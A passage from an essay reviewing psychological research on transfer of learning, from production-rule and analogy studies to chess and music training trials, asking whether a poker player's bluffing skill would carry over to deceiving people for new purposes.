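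The early evidence mostly supported the idea that transfer depends on shared elements. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes a study by Kessler in which people who practised reading LISP became much better at reading it than at writing it, and the reverse was true of people who practised writing it. In another experiment, which the National Academies chapter reports, people who had learned to recognise correct flight paths did better than others at recognising them but no better at producing them.

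Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm (1995), in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*, tested the principle of use-specificity more strictly. They wrote a simulation of reading and writing LISP, used it to predict how much would transfer between the two, and then trained people. The participants transferred substantially more than the simulation predicted. A further study suggested that this was because, as they practised, people had also built up a fuller knowledge of what the instructions mean, which they could use for either task. Psychologists call this factual knowledge declarative, in contrast to the procedural knowledge in production rules. But the participants were still better at whichever task they had practised, as Anderson and colleagues note, so the claim of use-specificity was too strong rather than mistaken.

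Anderson's 1995 report describes a similar division. Students who had learned the programming language LISP, Prolog or Pascal were hardly any faster or more accurate at writing code in another of the three. They got through the instructions for the new language faster, but only in the passages about concepts the two languages shared. In a study of people who already knew two languages, solving a problem in one reduced the time they spent planning a solution in the other, but not the time they spent coding it. These programmers also tended to keep the method that had suited the first language when a different one would have been better in the second. In Anderson's summary, procedural knowledge gives high performance and low transfer, and declarative knowledge gives the opposite.

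In use-specificity, "use" means what a person does with knowledge, such as reading or writing code, rather than the purpose it serves. A student who writes LISP for a bank and then for a game has a new purpose but is still writing LISP. Reading and writing are different uses even if both serve the same purpose. Use-specificity is therefore not evidence that skill at deception is tied to its purpose. The nearest equivalent in deception is the difference between spotting lies and telling them. A cautious poker player who spent ten years folding weak hands and watching other people bluff would have practised mostly spotting lies, and that should worry her more than the change of purpose.

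### Steps without content

Taatgen thinks Singley and Anderson underestimated transfer because they treated production rules as the basic elements, and these rules are too large. A typical rule does several things at once and refers to particular content, such as a keystroke. To delete a line, a user presses control-k in Emacs, d in EDT and a full stop followed by d in ED. If we count these as three different rules, we miss that the user takes the same three steps each time: seeing that the instruction calls for a deletion, checking that it is time to act on it, and sending the right keystroke.

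In Taatgen's model, the mind has a workspace made up of slots, which hold what a person is currently seeing, remembering or about to do. The smallest elements of skill either compare the contents of two slots or copy the contents of one slot into another. The model has just under 1,200 possible comparisons and 504 possible copies. None of them contains anything specific to a task, because that content is held in separate slots.

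A beginner has to recall the instructions for a task and carry out these tiny steps one at a time. When the same steps keep occurring in the same order, the model combines them into larger units, which are faster to use but still contain nothing specific to the task. The model adds the task's details only in the last stage of learning, which produces an ordinary production rule that works for one task.

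Taatgen illustrates this with a model that counts from 2 to 5. The model stores the starting number, says it, and retrieves the next one from memory. If that isn't the last number, it stores the new number and repeats the process. To answer the question "Is a canary an animal?", the model starts with "canary", retrieves "bird", checks whether that is the target word, and continues to "animal". The two tasks have different content but share most of their steps, so after learning to count, the model can reuse the units it has built. To learn its first rule for the canary question, it only has to attach the new content.

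For the text editors, the model predicts that 66% of the skill of finding a line and 57% of the skill of changing it will transfer to Emacs. The observed figures were 61% and 62%, much closer to the model's predictions than to Singley and Anderson's, which were 39% and 27%. The model also predicts that the percentage transferred will fall with practice at the first task, because later practice mostly produces rules for that task alone. If that holds for bluffing, a smaller share of what the woman learned in her tenth year of poker would carry over than of what she learned in her first.

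Because the steps have no content, the theory allows for some far transfer. Taatgen simulated an experiment by Chein and Morrison in which people spent 20 sessions memorising sequences of letters while deciding whether strings of letters were words. They then did better than a control group on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. This conflict slows people down, but it slowed the participants less after the training.

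Taatgen argues that both tasks reward preparation. People remember more letters if they keep rehearsing them between interruptions, and a word's meaning distracts them less if they get ready to look at the ink before the word appears. In the model, both strategies use the same combination of steps: check what is on the screen, check an internal note of what you are doing, and update the note. Training the model to rehearse strengthened this combination. The model then prepared more often in the Stroop task, so the conflict between the word and its ink colour slowed it less. When Taatgen trained it to memorise letters without rehearsing, the conflict slowed it more than before. An untrained version did not change.

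This would reconcile the theory of identical elements with part of the theory of formal discipline, since training on one task could help with a very different one without strengthening any general capacity. Taatgen compares it to javelin throwing, which takes technique as well as muscle.

The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but it is weaker evidence that it does work in people. Taatgen built the model after Chein and Morrison had published their result, and chose a different learning speed for each of the four experiments in the article. In one of the others, the model predicted that practising simple tasks would make the control group worse at a memory test, but it did not. The model also starts with no experience, whereas any adult has been preparing for things since childhood. Taatgen accepts this and suggests that practice may make people more likely to use a strategy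 they already have. Several attempts to reproduce another well-known case of far transfer from memory training have failed, so it is not clear how much far transfer there is to explain.

In this model, the purpose of a lie would be part of its specific content. A practised liar with a new purpose would keep all the general units and have to attach only the new particulars. But the general units have no content, so they are not specific to lying. An actor or an interpreter also has to keep one thing in mind while saying another, and could build the same units without deceiving anybody. How much the woman gained from poker would then depend on how many of these units she still lacked when she started playing.

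## Transfer through a shared principle

In the theories of Thorndike, Anderson and Taatgen, someone can transfer a skill without understanding it if the new task uses something they have already practised. The American psychologist Charles Judd thought that people mainly carry over principles they understand. Someone who knows why a method works can adapt it to a case where the old habits would fail. A poker player may understand that a bluff works because her opponents have to judge her cards by her behaviour. If Judd was right, she could use that principle to deceive an auditor, even if nothing she does at the card table would look natural in an office.

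### Shooting at a target under water

In 1908 Judd described an experiment that he and a colleague named Scholckow had run with fifth- and sixth-grade boys, who threw small darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aims at where the target appears to be will miss. One group had heard a full explanation of this bending, called refraction, and the other had not. At first the two groups did about equally well, because all the boys still had to learn to throw the dart. When Judd reduced the water to four inches, the boys without the theory kept making large errors, while those with it adjusted very quickly.

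Judd's account has too little detail to check. He did not report how many boys took part, exactly what he told them or how they scored.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment in 1941 and reported it in full. They replaced the darts, which bounced off the water and were hard to aim, with an air gun, so that the boys only had to work out where to aim. In a separate test, 34 boys throwing darts from eight feet missed a seven-inch target with 1,520 of their 3,400 throws. With an air gun, boys missed a target half that size only four times in 420 shots, from almost twice the distance.

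Ninety eighth-grade boys took part, in three groups of 30. The control group got no explanation. Group A read a short text about refraction, with a diagram of a rock in a lake. Group B read the same text plus one sentence stating that the real rock is farther from its image in a deeper lake. Under six inches of water, the target appeared about three inches from its true position; under two inches, it appeared about one inch away. The table shows the average number of shots the boys needed before they could hit the centre three times in a row.

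| Group | Six inches of water | Two inches of water | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.1 | 6.0 | 34% |
| A: explanation | 8.5 | 5.4 | 37% |
| B: explanation and added sentence | 7.7 | 4.6 | 40% |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that theory helps transfer, as Judd had said. Their figures support this only weakly. Group B was about 1.4 shots ahead of the control group at both depths, so the explanation helped as much at the first depth as after the change. The control group also adapted, unlike Judd's confused boys, and most of the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference is group B's lead at two inches. The experiment does suggest that boys can read a principle on paper and use it with a gun, and that one sentence about what is going to change may help them as much as the rest of the explanation.

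Judd's idea is also closer to Thorndike's than it looks. Thorndike counted general principles and ideas of method among his identical elements, so he could have said that the boys' two tasks shared the principle of refraction. But if people transfer principles, transfer can fail in a way that practice at shared movements would not lead us to expect, because someone may know the right principle and never think of it.

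### The general and the tumour

The best-known experiments on this kind of failure use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The task is to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. People rarely think of this. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants did, and both had some prompting.

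In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same structure as the medical problem before they tried to solve it. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all are mined so that a small group can pass safely while a large force will set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress together. Solving the medical problem by recognizing that it shares this structure is analogical transfer.

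To do this, a person has to retrieve the story from memory while working on the patient's problem. They then have to map it, matching the fortress with the tumour and the army with the rays, and apply it by working out what "divide the army" could mean for rays. In several experiments, Gick and Holyoak varied whether people got the story and whether they got a hint to use it.

| What people had read | Hint to use it? | Found the answer |
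|---|---|---|
| No story (50 people) | No | 8% |
| Fortress story, still in front of them (47) | Yes | 76% |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones, from memory (15) | No | 20% |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones, from memory (12) | Yes | 92% |
| Fortress story alone, from memory (37) | Not yet | 43% |
| The same 37 people | After the hint | 76% |

The groups with three stories show most clearly that transfer fails at retrieval. Most people could map the fortress story onto the problem and apply it, but did not retrieve it without a hint. The two groups remembered the story equally well, recalling 34 of its 43 statements without the hint and 32 with it. The hint was only that one of the stories might help, yet 11 of the 12 people who got it solved the problem, compared with three of the 15 who did not get it. Twelve of those 15 said it had never occurred to them to use the stories.

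These groups were small, and the results were less extreme in the experiment with 37 people. Sixteen found the answer before the hint, 12 found it with the hint, and nine never did. Retrieval was still the most common point of failure. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing people with and without a hint as a standard way to study retrieval, and people usually do better with the hint.

The later steps can fail too. One student saw only that the general had found out something new, and suggested that the doctor might too. This comparison was too vague to solve the problem. Others had trouble applying the idea because soldiers and rays behave differently. When Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem, some had the small groups meet near the fortress before attacking, but rays can't be stopped and gathered beside a tumour before they enter it.

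An analogy can also lead people to a wrong answer. Some students suggested that the general send small groups one after another down a single road. Of these, 42% later suggested spreading the doctor's treatments over time, compared with 14% of the rest. Spreading the treatments doesn't work, because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour. Even the correct analogy narrowed people's thinking. Those who had read the fortress story offered an average of 1.2 other ideas, compared with 2.1 for those who had read no story. A practised liar might similarly reuse a lie that worked before and overlook a better one.

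### The same solution for a different purpose

In one of their experiments, Gick and Holyoak changed the general's purpose. A second version of the story has the same fortress and roads, but no mines and no attack. The dictator wants a parade that people can see and hear throughout the country, and the general will lose his rank if it fails to impress. The general again divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads, and the wording of this part is almost unchanged. Of the people who read this version, 49% solved the medical problem, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack.

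The change of purpose made the old solution harder to use. Trouble recalling the story can't explain the drop, because everyone got the hint and could reread it. But the parade also changed what dividing the army had to achieve. In the attack, dividing the army gets a full-strength force to one point without setting off the mines, which corresponds to getting a full-strength dose to the tumour. In the parade, it spreads the soldiers out so that more people see them. The drop therefore doesn't show that a skill learned for one end is less useful for another. If the general had attacked the fortress to loot it instead of to free the country, his final end would have been different and the match with the tumour just as good.

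By the same reasoning, whether skill at lying transfers would depend less on the liar's final goal than on what the false belief has to do. A method that stops people asking questions can hide a party or a theft. But if the woman wants to impress an employer with a degree she doesn't have, she needs the employer to believe something remarkable, and practice at avoiding attention may not help.

People may also be poor judges of such differences. A separate group of students, who saw the converging rays listed among several possible answers, rated the parade and the attack about equally likely to make someone think of that answer. But the attack helped much more when students had to find the answer themselves. Similarly, two lies could seem equally useful as practice for a third even though one is more useful than the other.

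### What brings a principle to mind

If people fail mainly because they don't think of what they know, storing it in a form that comes to mind more easily should help. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first had people summarise a single story or gave them a statement of its underlying principle, but neither helped much. Giving people two stories to compare worked better. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who extended this research, write that people who had compared two such stories solved the medical problem more often than those who had read one, both before and after a hint. The better people described what the stories had in common, the more likely they were to solve it.

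Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. Comparing two cases makes their shared structure stand out. Someone who reads only about the general has no particular reason to separate the idea of converging forces from armies and fortresses. Comparing the general with a firefighter requires leaving out the army, since it appears in only one of the cases.

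Teachers can also present a principle with hardly any content attached, as they do in algebra. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, compared two school topics that rest on the same mathematics. In an arithmetic progression, each number is larger than the last by a fixed amount. Under constant acceleration, a moving object gains a fixed amount of speed every second. One formula gives the total in both cases, where n is the number of terms:

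total = n × (first + last) / 2

A mechanic cutting nine metal rods whose lengths rise in equal steps from 6 to 10 feet needs 9 × (6 + 10) / 2, or 72 feet of metal. A jet that accelerates steadily along a runway, covering 25 metres in the first second and 375 metres in the eighth, travels 8 × (25 + 375) / 2, or 1,600 metres, in those eight seconds.

In the first experiment, six able ninth-graders studied the algebra chapter and six studied the physics chapter until they had mastered it. The next day, each student got three problems from the topic they had not studied, presented as a pretest for a new chapter. Nobody told them that the topics were related. The algebra students used the method they had learned on 13 of 18 physics problems, or 72%. The physics students used theirs on two of 18 algebra problems, both worked by the same girl.

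The physics students and the algebra students both got 94% of the answers right, so a test that counted only right answers would have shown no difference. But most of the physics students used slower methods, such as adding up the terms one by one. On the problem that asked for a total, they took almost four minutes, while the algebra students took about two on the matching physics problem.

The students thought aloud as they worked. The algebra students put the numbers straight into their formula and gave no sign that the problems were unfamiliar. The girl who transferred from physics had a much harder time. Her problem was about a tree whose diameter increased by the same amount every month, which reminded her of acceleration. She decided that the diameter at the start was "like the beginning speed", worried that she had no proof of this, and tried the formula anyway. In her next problem,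 about the metal rods, she already spoke of "the first amount" instead of a speed. Working out one analogy seems to have brought her closer to the general principle.

Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to the conditions that students attach to a formula. Physics students learn theirs as a rule about moving bodies, with units such as metres per second. They learn to ignore some details, such as whether the body is a car or a train and why it is making the trip. So even this narrower knowledge could have transferred to a problem with a different purpose, and it failed to transfer because the subject changed.

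Each group had only six students, so the exact percentages mean little, but an earlier classroom study found nearly the same pattern, with 72% transfer in one direction and none in the other. In further experiments, algebra students recognised the motion problems even if all their examples had been about a single subject, such as money. Bassok and Holyoak had suggested that years of word problems might teach students that the story in a problem rarely matters. The experiments also found that algebra students transferred less when the physics problems came in the middle of a discussion of motion.

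Most people probably learn bluffing as a rule about cards and chips, much as the physics students learned acceleration as a rule about moving objects. If so, a poker player would find it easier to bluff in another card game for a new reason than to recognize that a conversation about invoices also calls for bluffing.

### Training in a general rule

Algebra is unusual because its rules have so little content. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) tested whether people can learn to apply an abstract rule, the law of large numbers, to ordinary life. Under this law, a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from. In one problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day, winning on the right one and losing on the left. An old man who has played both for years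 tells him that the right one is fixed and that players will lose on it more often. Keith concludes that the old man is wrong. A good answer is that Keith is relying on far fewer games than the old man.

Some participants read a four-page explanation of the law that used blue and red gumballs drawn from an urn. Others worked through three examples from a single area of life. Everyone then answered 18 questions in their own words. Six involved obvious chance, as with the slot machines, six involved measurable things, such as car repairs and sports results, and six involved personal impressions, such as which of two colleges a student would like better. The researchers scored each answer from 1 (no statistical reasoning) to 3 (good statistical reasoning). They left out three questions that they had included to see whether people would use the law where it did not apply.

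Both kinds of training led people to reason statistically more often and better. Those who had seen examples from one area improved as much in the other areas as in that one. This is good evidence for Judd's view, because gumballs share very little with choosing a college except the principle.

However, the test booklet told the trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. As in the radiation experiments, a hint like this makes retrieval much easier. In a further experiment, Fong and colleagues gave no hint. They telephoned students who were taking a statistics course, in what appeared to be a survey about sport. Students reached late in the course were more likely to give statistical explanations on some of the questions than students reached at the start, so some of the training came to mind without a reminder.

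### Automatic and deliberate transfer

The algebra students saw the connection at once, while the girl from the physics group had to search for it. Perkins and Salomon describe a similar difference between low-road and high-road transfer. In low-road transfer, a situation resembles earlier practice closely enough to trigger a well-learned habit. For example, a car driver who climbs into a truck reaches for the steering wheel without thinking. In high-road transfer, a person deliberately draws an idea from one situation and looks for a use for it in another. They may do this in advance, as when a chess player wonders where else it would help to control the centre. Or they may meet a problem and search their memory for a similar one, as the girl did with the tree.

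Low-road transfer takes no effort, but it only works between situations that closely resemble each other. High-road transfer can connect very different situations, but it takes effort, which people given the fortress story seldom made until they got a hint. The algebra students applied an abstract rule as readily as a habit, which shows that the two kinds of transfer can combine.

The poker player might benefit from both kinds of transfer. If the auditor sits across a table and watches her face, her habit of not reacting may start by itself, whether or not it suits a conversation. She would probably have to stop and think about what a bluff is before she could work out what the auditor already knows and which question would be dangerous.

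### Whether a hint spoils the test

The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected in 1993 that many of the successes in this field are not transfer. If an experimenter tells people to use an earlier story and they do, he argued, they are following instructions. He believed that real transfer is rare and concluded, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them" (quoted in Econlib's *More golden advice from Douglas Detterman*, 2011).

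Detterman's objection is sound if the question is how often people transfer what they know in everyday life, where no experimenter gives them a hint. The relevant figures from Gick and Holyoak are then 20% and 43%, not 76% and 92%. Even those may be too high, since people had read the story shortly before, in the same session. But Gick and Holyoak ran the experiment with and without a hint and used the difference to find out which step fails, and Detterman's objection doesn't affect that finding.

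John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz replied to the pessimists in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), arguing that the usual tests demand too much. People have to solve a new problem immediately and alone, without looking anything up or trying again. Outside a laboratory, they can usually take their time, get help, look things up and try again, so Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring how well earlier learning has prepared people to learn. In one example, fifth-graders and college students had to write a plan to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups wrote poor plans, which suggests that the college students' extra years of schooling had not transferred. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out next, the fifth-graders asked about individual birds, such as how big they are and what they eat, while the college students asked about the habitat the eagles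 depend on.

The example is only suggestive, because college students differ from ten-year-olds in much more than schooling. Believers in transfer could also explain away any failure by saying that the benefit will come later. An experimenter can guard against this by giving both groups the same chance to learn and measuring how much of it they need, as Payne's formula does. For example, the boys in Judd's experiment who knew the theory were no better at first, but they did better than the others when the water level changed and they had to learn again.

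The poker player could likewise learn during her interview, from a frown or an unexpected question, but only if the auditor lets her continue. If one obvious lie about the accounts ended the interview, the strict kind of test would be the right one for her.

### The hint that a liar already has

None of these experiments involved lying, so applying them to deception is an inference. People failed to use the fortress story mostly because they had no cue that it was relevant. Someone who has decided to deceive knows that she is deceiving, and this can remind her of earlier deceptions much as the hint reminded people of the stories, so the results with a hint are the better guide to her case. Deceiving for a new purpose need not remove this reminder, because she still knows that she is deceiving.

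Her hint is weaker than the one in the experiments, though. Gick and Holyoak's participants had at most three stories to search, while the poker player has ten years of card games. She may also not think of poker as deception, since everyone at the table has agreed to it. Even if poker comes to mind, she still has to map it onto the interview and apply it.

Someone who has not thought of deceiving gets no hint. Suppose the same woman asks her employer for a raise. She has no other job offer, and the employer cannot know that. Her position is close to that of a player with a weak hand, and she would recognise it immediately at the card table. In the office she may simply say that she has no other offer, because bluffing never occurs to her.

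## Whether chess and music lessons improve other abilities

The woman who forgets to bluff when she asks for a raise might still benefit from poker if it had improved her thinking in general. A sharper memory or more self-control would help her even if she didn't think of poker while asking. This idea is a modern version of formal discipline, the doctrine that Thorndike attacked. Its supporters now argue that chess, music and other demanding activities strengthen general abilities such as attention, reasoning and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), which then help with any task that needs them.

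If chess and music lessons improve other abilities, practice at lying has no special value. Chess or the violin might strengthen the same abilities that lying does, so an honest person could become a more capable liar by learning the violin.

Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, describe three explanations of how music might have such broad benefits. It might raise general intelligence directly. It might strengthen working memory, which would make reasoning and learning easier. Or it might sharpen children's hearing, helping them distinguish speech sounds and learn to read sooner. The last explanation is closer to Thorndike's theory than to formal discipline, because music and speech would share an element, the need to distinguish similar sounds.

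### Why chess players and musicians score higher

Chess players do better than non-players on tests of planning, numerical ability and reasoning. *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument*, by Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, pooled studies of this difference and found that it was about half a standard deviation. Musicians also tend to do better than other people on tests of memory, attention and intelligence.

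These differences do not show that chess or music improved anyone's mind. Basketball players are taller than average because tall people are more likely to take up the game and stay with it. Similarly, people who reason well may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing. Comparing existing players with everyone else can't separate the two explanations.

Twins offer a better comparison because they grow up in the same home and share much or all of their genes. Sala and Gobet cite a study by Mosing and colleagues in which twins with more musical training had no higher IQs than their co-twins. In another study they cite, musical aptitude predicted adults' reasoning ability, but the amount of training did not. This evidence suggests that most of the musicians' advantage existed before the lessons, although twins who choose different hobbies may differ in other ways too. An experimenter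 can avoid that problem by deciding who gets the lessons.

### Chess lessons in schools

The experiments on chess looked promising in 2016, when Sala and Gobet pooled 24 studies in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* The studies covered 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The average effect was 0.338 standard deviations, enough to put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the control group. The effect was 0.382 for mathematics and 0.248 for reading, and longer courses tended to have larger effects.

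However, none of the 24 studies had the design that Sala and Gobet considered ideal, with tests before and after the lessons, random assignment, and both an active and a passive control group. Almost none had an active control group. Most children like chess, and Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017) point out in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* that this enthusiasm may make them more motivated at school generally. If so, another enjoyable activity might have worked just as well.

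*Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) tested chess on a much larger scale, in 100 English primary schools with 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten. In schools chosen at random, experienced players from the charity Chess in Schools and Communities taught 30 hours of chess over one school year, usually in place of music or physical education. The other schools kept their normal timetable. A year after the lessons ended, the children took England's national tests for the end of primary school. Those who had learned chess did no better in mathematics, science or reading. Chess also didn't help children from families poor enough to qualify for free school meals.

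The teachers had been very positive about what chess did for their pupils' skills and behaviour, and only 8% of the pupils said they didn't like the lessons. The teachers may have noticed something that a national test doesn't measure, or they may have mistaken enthusiasm for improvement, which experimenters use tests to avoid.

Sala, Foley and Gobet, of whom Foley belonged to the charity that had taught the lessons, doubted the result. They argued that the tests came too late to detect a short-term gain, and that many pupils had little room to improve, since the average mark in mathematics was 70% and about half the children scored above 75%. The lack of room can't explain much, because marks had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An effect of 0.382 would therefore have been worth nearly eight points, and half the pupils had at least 25 points to gain. The objection about timing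 is stronger, because chess may have helped for a few months. Even so, a benefit that disappears within a year would be disappointing if the lessons were meant to strengthen the mind.

A few months later, Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, took a more favourable view of the English trial. They wrote that the children had not shown even a placebo effect, and that this supported the view that far transfer is difficult. They also reported two experiments of their own in Italian schools, both with active control groups.

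In one experiment, 233 children had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of checkers or only their normal lessons, and then tried six mathematics problems. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group solved an average of 1.64, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. In the other experiment, 52 children had 15 hours of chess, 15 hours of the board game Go or their normal lessons, with the games replacing lessons in mathematics and science. The chess class solved an average of 2.30 problems, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60. The difference between chess and normal lessons was not statistically significant in either experiment. Neither experiment is strong evidence alone, though both are consistent with the English trial. The researchers did not assign classes at random in the larger experiment, and the smaller one had only one class per condition, so one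 good teacher could have affected its result.

Later trials have not supported the idea that such lessons improve other abilities. In *Stalemate?*, Choi Mendizábal, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) studied 12-year-olds in Catalonia, where schools were introducing chess in stages. After a year, pupils in the chess programme knew more about chess and played it better than the control group. However, they showed no significant advantage in critical thinking or attention, and no significant difference in patience or willingness to take risks.

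An earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes* (2019), found that primary school pupils in a developing country were less averse to risk almost a year after an intensive chess course. Their mathematics scores also rose, but that result became less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Lower aversion to risk could matter for deception, since a bluff is a gamble, but it would probably affect willingness to bluff more than skill at it.

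*Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a trial presented in April 2026, had somewhat better results. Researchers assigned 42 American classrooms, in schools with many low-income families, to chess or a control group. The chess classes had 32 weekly lessons that explicitly linked chess to patterns, geometry and graphs. Overall, the effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06 to .08), though fourth-graders made significant gains in graphing and patterns. The lessons taught some mathematics along with the chess, so any benefit could come from shared content. For example, a child who learns to read coordinates on a chessboard could get better at reading them on a graph without any general improvement in thinking.

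### The dispute over music lessons

There are more experiments on music than on chess, and researchers disagree more about the music results. Sala and Gobet (2020) analysed 54 studies of children aged 3 to 16, with 6,984 participants and 254 comparisons between a music group and a control group. They left out tests of musical skill because they wanted to know whether music lessons improved other abilities.

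The average effect was 0.184, but it depended on the type of control group. Sala and Gobet then removed three studies in which the groups had differed greatly in IQ before the lessons, and a few extreme results from the studies with passive control groups. After this, the effect also seemed to depend on whether participants had been randomly assigned.

| Studies | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| All 54 studies | 0.184 |
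| Passive control group | 0.228 |
| Active control group | 0.056 |
| Passive control group, no random assignment (after removals) | 0.246 |
| Passive control group, random assignment (after removals) | 0.064 |
| Active control group (after removals) | −0.021 |

Sala and Gobet concluded that music training has no effect on children's general abilities or schoolwork, and that the positive average effect came from weaker studies. They add that the two largest randomised trials, including one of the Venezuelan music programme El Sistema, found no benefit for any cognitive or academic skill. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, which pools chess experiments and music experiments separately, also reports larger effects in lower-quality studies.

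Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reran the analysis with Sala and Gobet's own data and program and came to the opposite conclusion. Their main objection is that some of the active control groups practised skills closely related to the ones tested. In 18 of the comparisons, the control children practised the sounds of language and were tested on them. In two more they practised reading and took a reading test, and in one they had art lessons and took a test of visual form. The control children needed only near transfer to do well, while the music children needed far transfer. If the two groups score the same, music may have helped as much as direct practice did.

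The average effect of music rose from 0.184 to 0.208 without those 21 comparisons, and to 0.243 when Bigand and Tillmann also removed results from studies that had not tested the children beforehand. Neither random assignment nor the type of control group made a significant difference in these analyses.

Bigand and Tillmann also found that the result for random assignment depended on choices in the analysis. Sala and Gobet had removed five extreme results, although their program identified nine, and had tested each possible influence separately, although elsewhere they had tested them together. With these choices, the difference between randomised and non-randomised studies was just significant (p = .042). It was not significant when Bigand and Tillmann tested the influences together (p = .08), and it was further from significance with all nine results removed (p = .19).

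The two pairs disagree partly about which question a control group should help answer. If a school is choosing between music and reading practice to improve reading, the control group should practise reading. But to find out whether music has any general effect, researchers need a control group that does something as remote from the test as music is, such as sport. Bigand and Tillmann are right that the 21 comparisons don't suit this second purpose.

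But their own average is still largely subject to the placebo problem. Of the 233 remaining comparisons, 144 used passive control groups, and these raise the average. If we weight every comparison equally, a cruder method than either pair used, leaving out the 21 raises the average for active control groups from 0.056 to only about 0.10. The lack of a significant difference between types of control group also doesn't show that they give the same results, since there may be too few studies to detect a difference.

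The randomised studies don't settle the matter either. Their average effect is 0.064, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.116 to 0.244, which includes both no effect and the effect that Bigand and Tillmann propose. A true effect between zero and 0.2 would fit most of this evidence. Even an effect of 0.2 would put the average child with music lessons ahead of only about 58% of those without. Bigand and Tillmann reply that such a gain is worthwhile for a cheap activity that children enjoy, but accept that firmer conclusions need better experiments.

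Newer analyses report larger benefits from music training for executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour. *Boosting executive function in children aged 3–12 through musical training* (Cai, Kang and Xu, 2025) pooled 46 articles and found an average effect of 0.350. The largest improvement was in inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* (Lu, Shi and Musib, 2025) found effects of 0.38 for inhibitory control and 0.35 for working memory across ten studies.

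Memory and inhibition would be useful to a liar, who has to remember what the listener knows while holding back the truth. However, a positive average effect is not enough to show that lessons improve them. Chess lessons had an average effect of 0.338 in 2016, before researchers tested them in larger and better-controlled trials. Sala and Gobet also looked separately at memory and at speed, a category that included tests of inhibition, and found no significant difference between these and the other outcomes.

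The negative results also call for caution, because general abilities may grow only after long practice. Half of the music programmes in the 2020 analysis lasted 30 hours or less, whereas the poker player has played for ten years. Cai and colleagues found larger effects from longer training, as Sala and Gobet had for chess. But the programmes in the 2020 analysis ranged from 2 to 507 hours, and the longer ones were not significantly more effective. The twin results are also evidence against this explanation, since musical training outside experiments can last for years.

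### What a chess master remembers

If chess doesn't strengthen the mind in general, something else must explain why masters are so much better at it than beginners. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied three players, from a master to a novice. In one task, each player saw a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The master replaced far more pieces correctly than the novice when the positions came from real games, but lost this advantage when the pieces were scattered at random. A generally better memory should have helped with both kinds of position.

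Chase and Simon explained the difference with chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as a single unit. A reader can remember a 30-letter sentence after one glance, but not 30 random letters, because the sentence contains only a few words. To identify the chunks, Chase and Simon watched how the players rebuilt the positions. The master placed several pieces quickly, paused, then placed several more. Chase and Simon took the long pauses as boundaries between chunks. In another task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and Chase and Simon treated each new glance at the board as a boundary.

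Later experiments showed that strong players do have a small but fairly reliable advantage on random positions. Their general memory may be slightly better, but chunks could also explain the advantage. Researchers usually estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, and even a random arrangement will contain a few by chance. Players also remember real positions less well in mirror image, which suggests that they learn each pattern in a particular place on the board.

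If expertise consists largely of such patterns, it should be narrow, and it seems to be narrow even within chess. Players specialise in certain openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game. Sala and Gobet describe a study by Bilalić and colleagues in which masters had to remember positions or find the best move in them. Their performance fell by about one standard deviation when the positions came from openings they didn't specialise in.

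If poker expertise is similar, a player has learned thousands of patterns of bets, hesitations and glances, few of which would occur in a conversation about invoices.

### A new task or a new reason

In the school trials, children learned one activity and took tests in another. Nobody compared how well a player who had learned chess for prize money played for money and for pride. If only the reason for playing changed, the board, the rules and the useful patterns would stay the same. If a master's skill comes from chunks, nearly all of it should survive, because a chunk concerns where the pieces stand, not what the player hopes to gain. The new motive might still affect play in other ways. Someone playing for pride may prepare less, or try a showy attack they would never risk with money at stake.

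Expecting poker to help a woman explain false accounts to an auditor is like expecting chess to help with mathematics, and the weak results from chess lessons are a reason to doubt it. If she has been hiding her husband's party from him and now has to hide it from his mother, she is more like a chess master facing an unfamiliar opening. If she tells her husband the same story about working late, but now to hide a poker game instead of his party, only her purpose has changed, as when someone plays for pride instead of money. The trials of chess and music lessons give no reason to think she would tell it any worse. Bilalić's masters lost much of their advantage in unfamiliar openings even though their purpose, finding the best move, stayed the same.

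## Whether brain training improves untrained abilities

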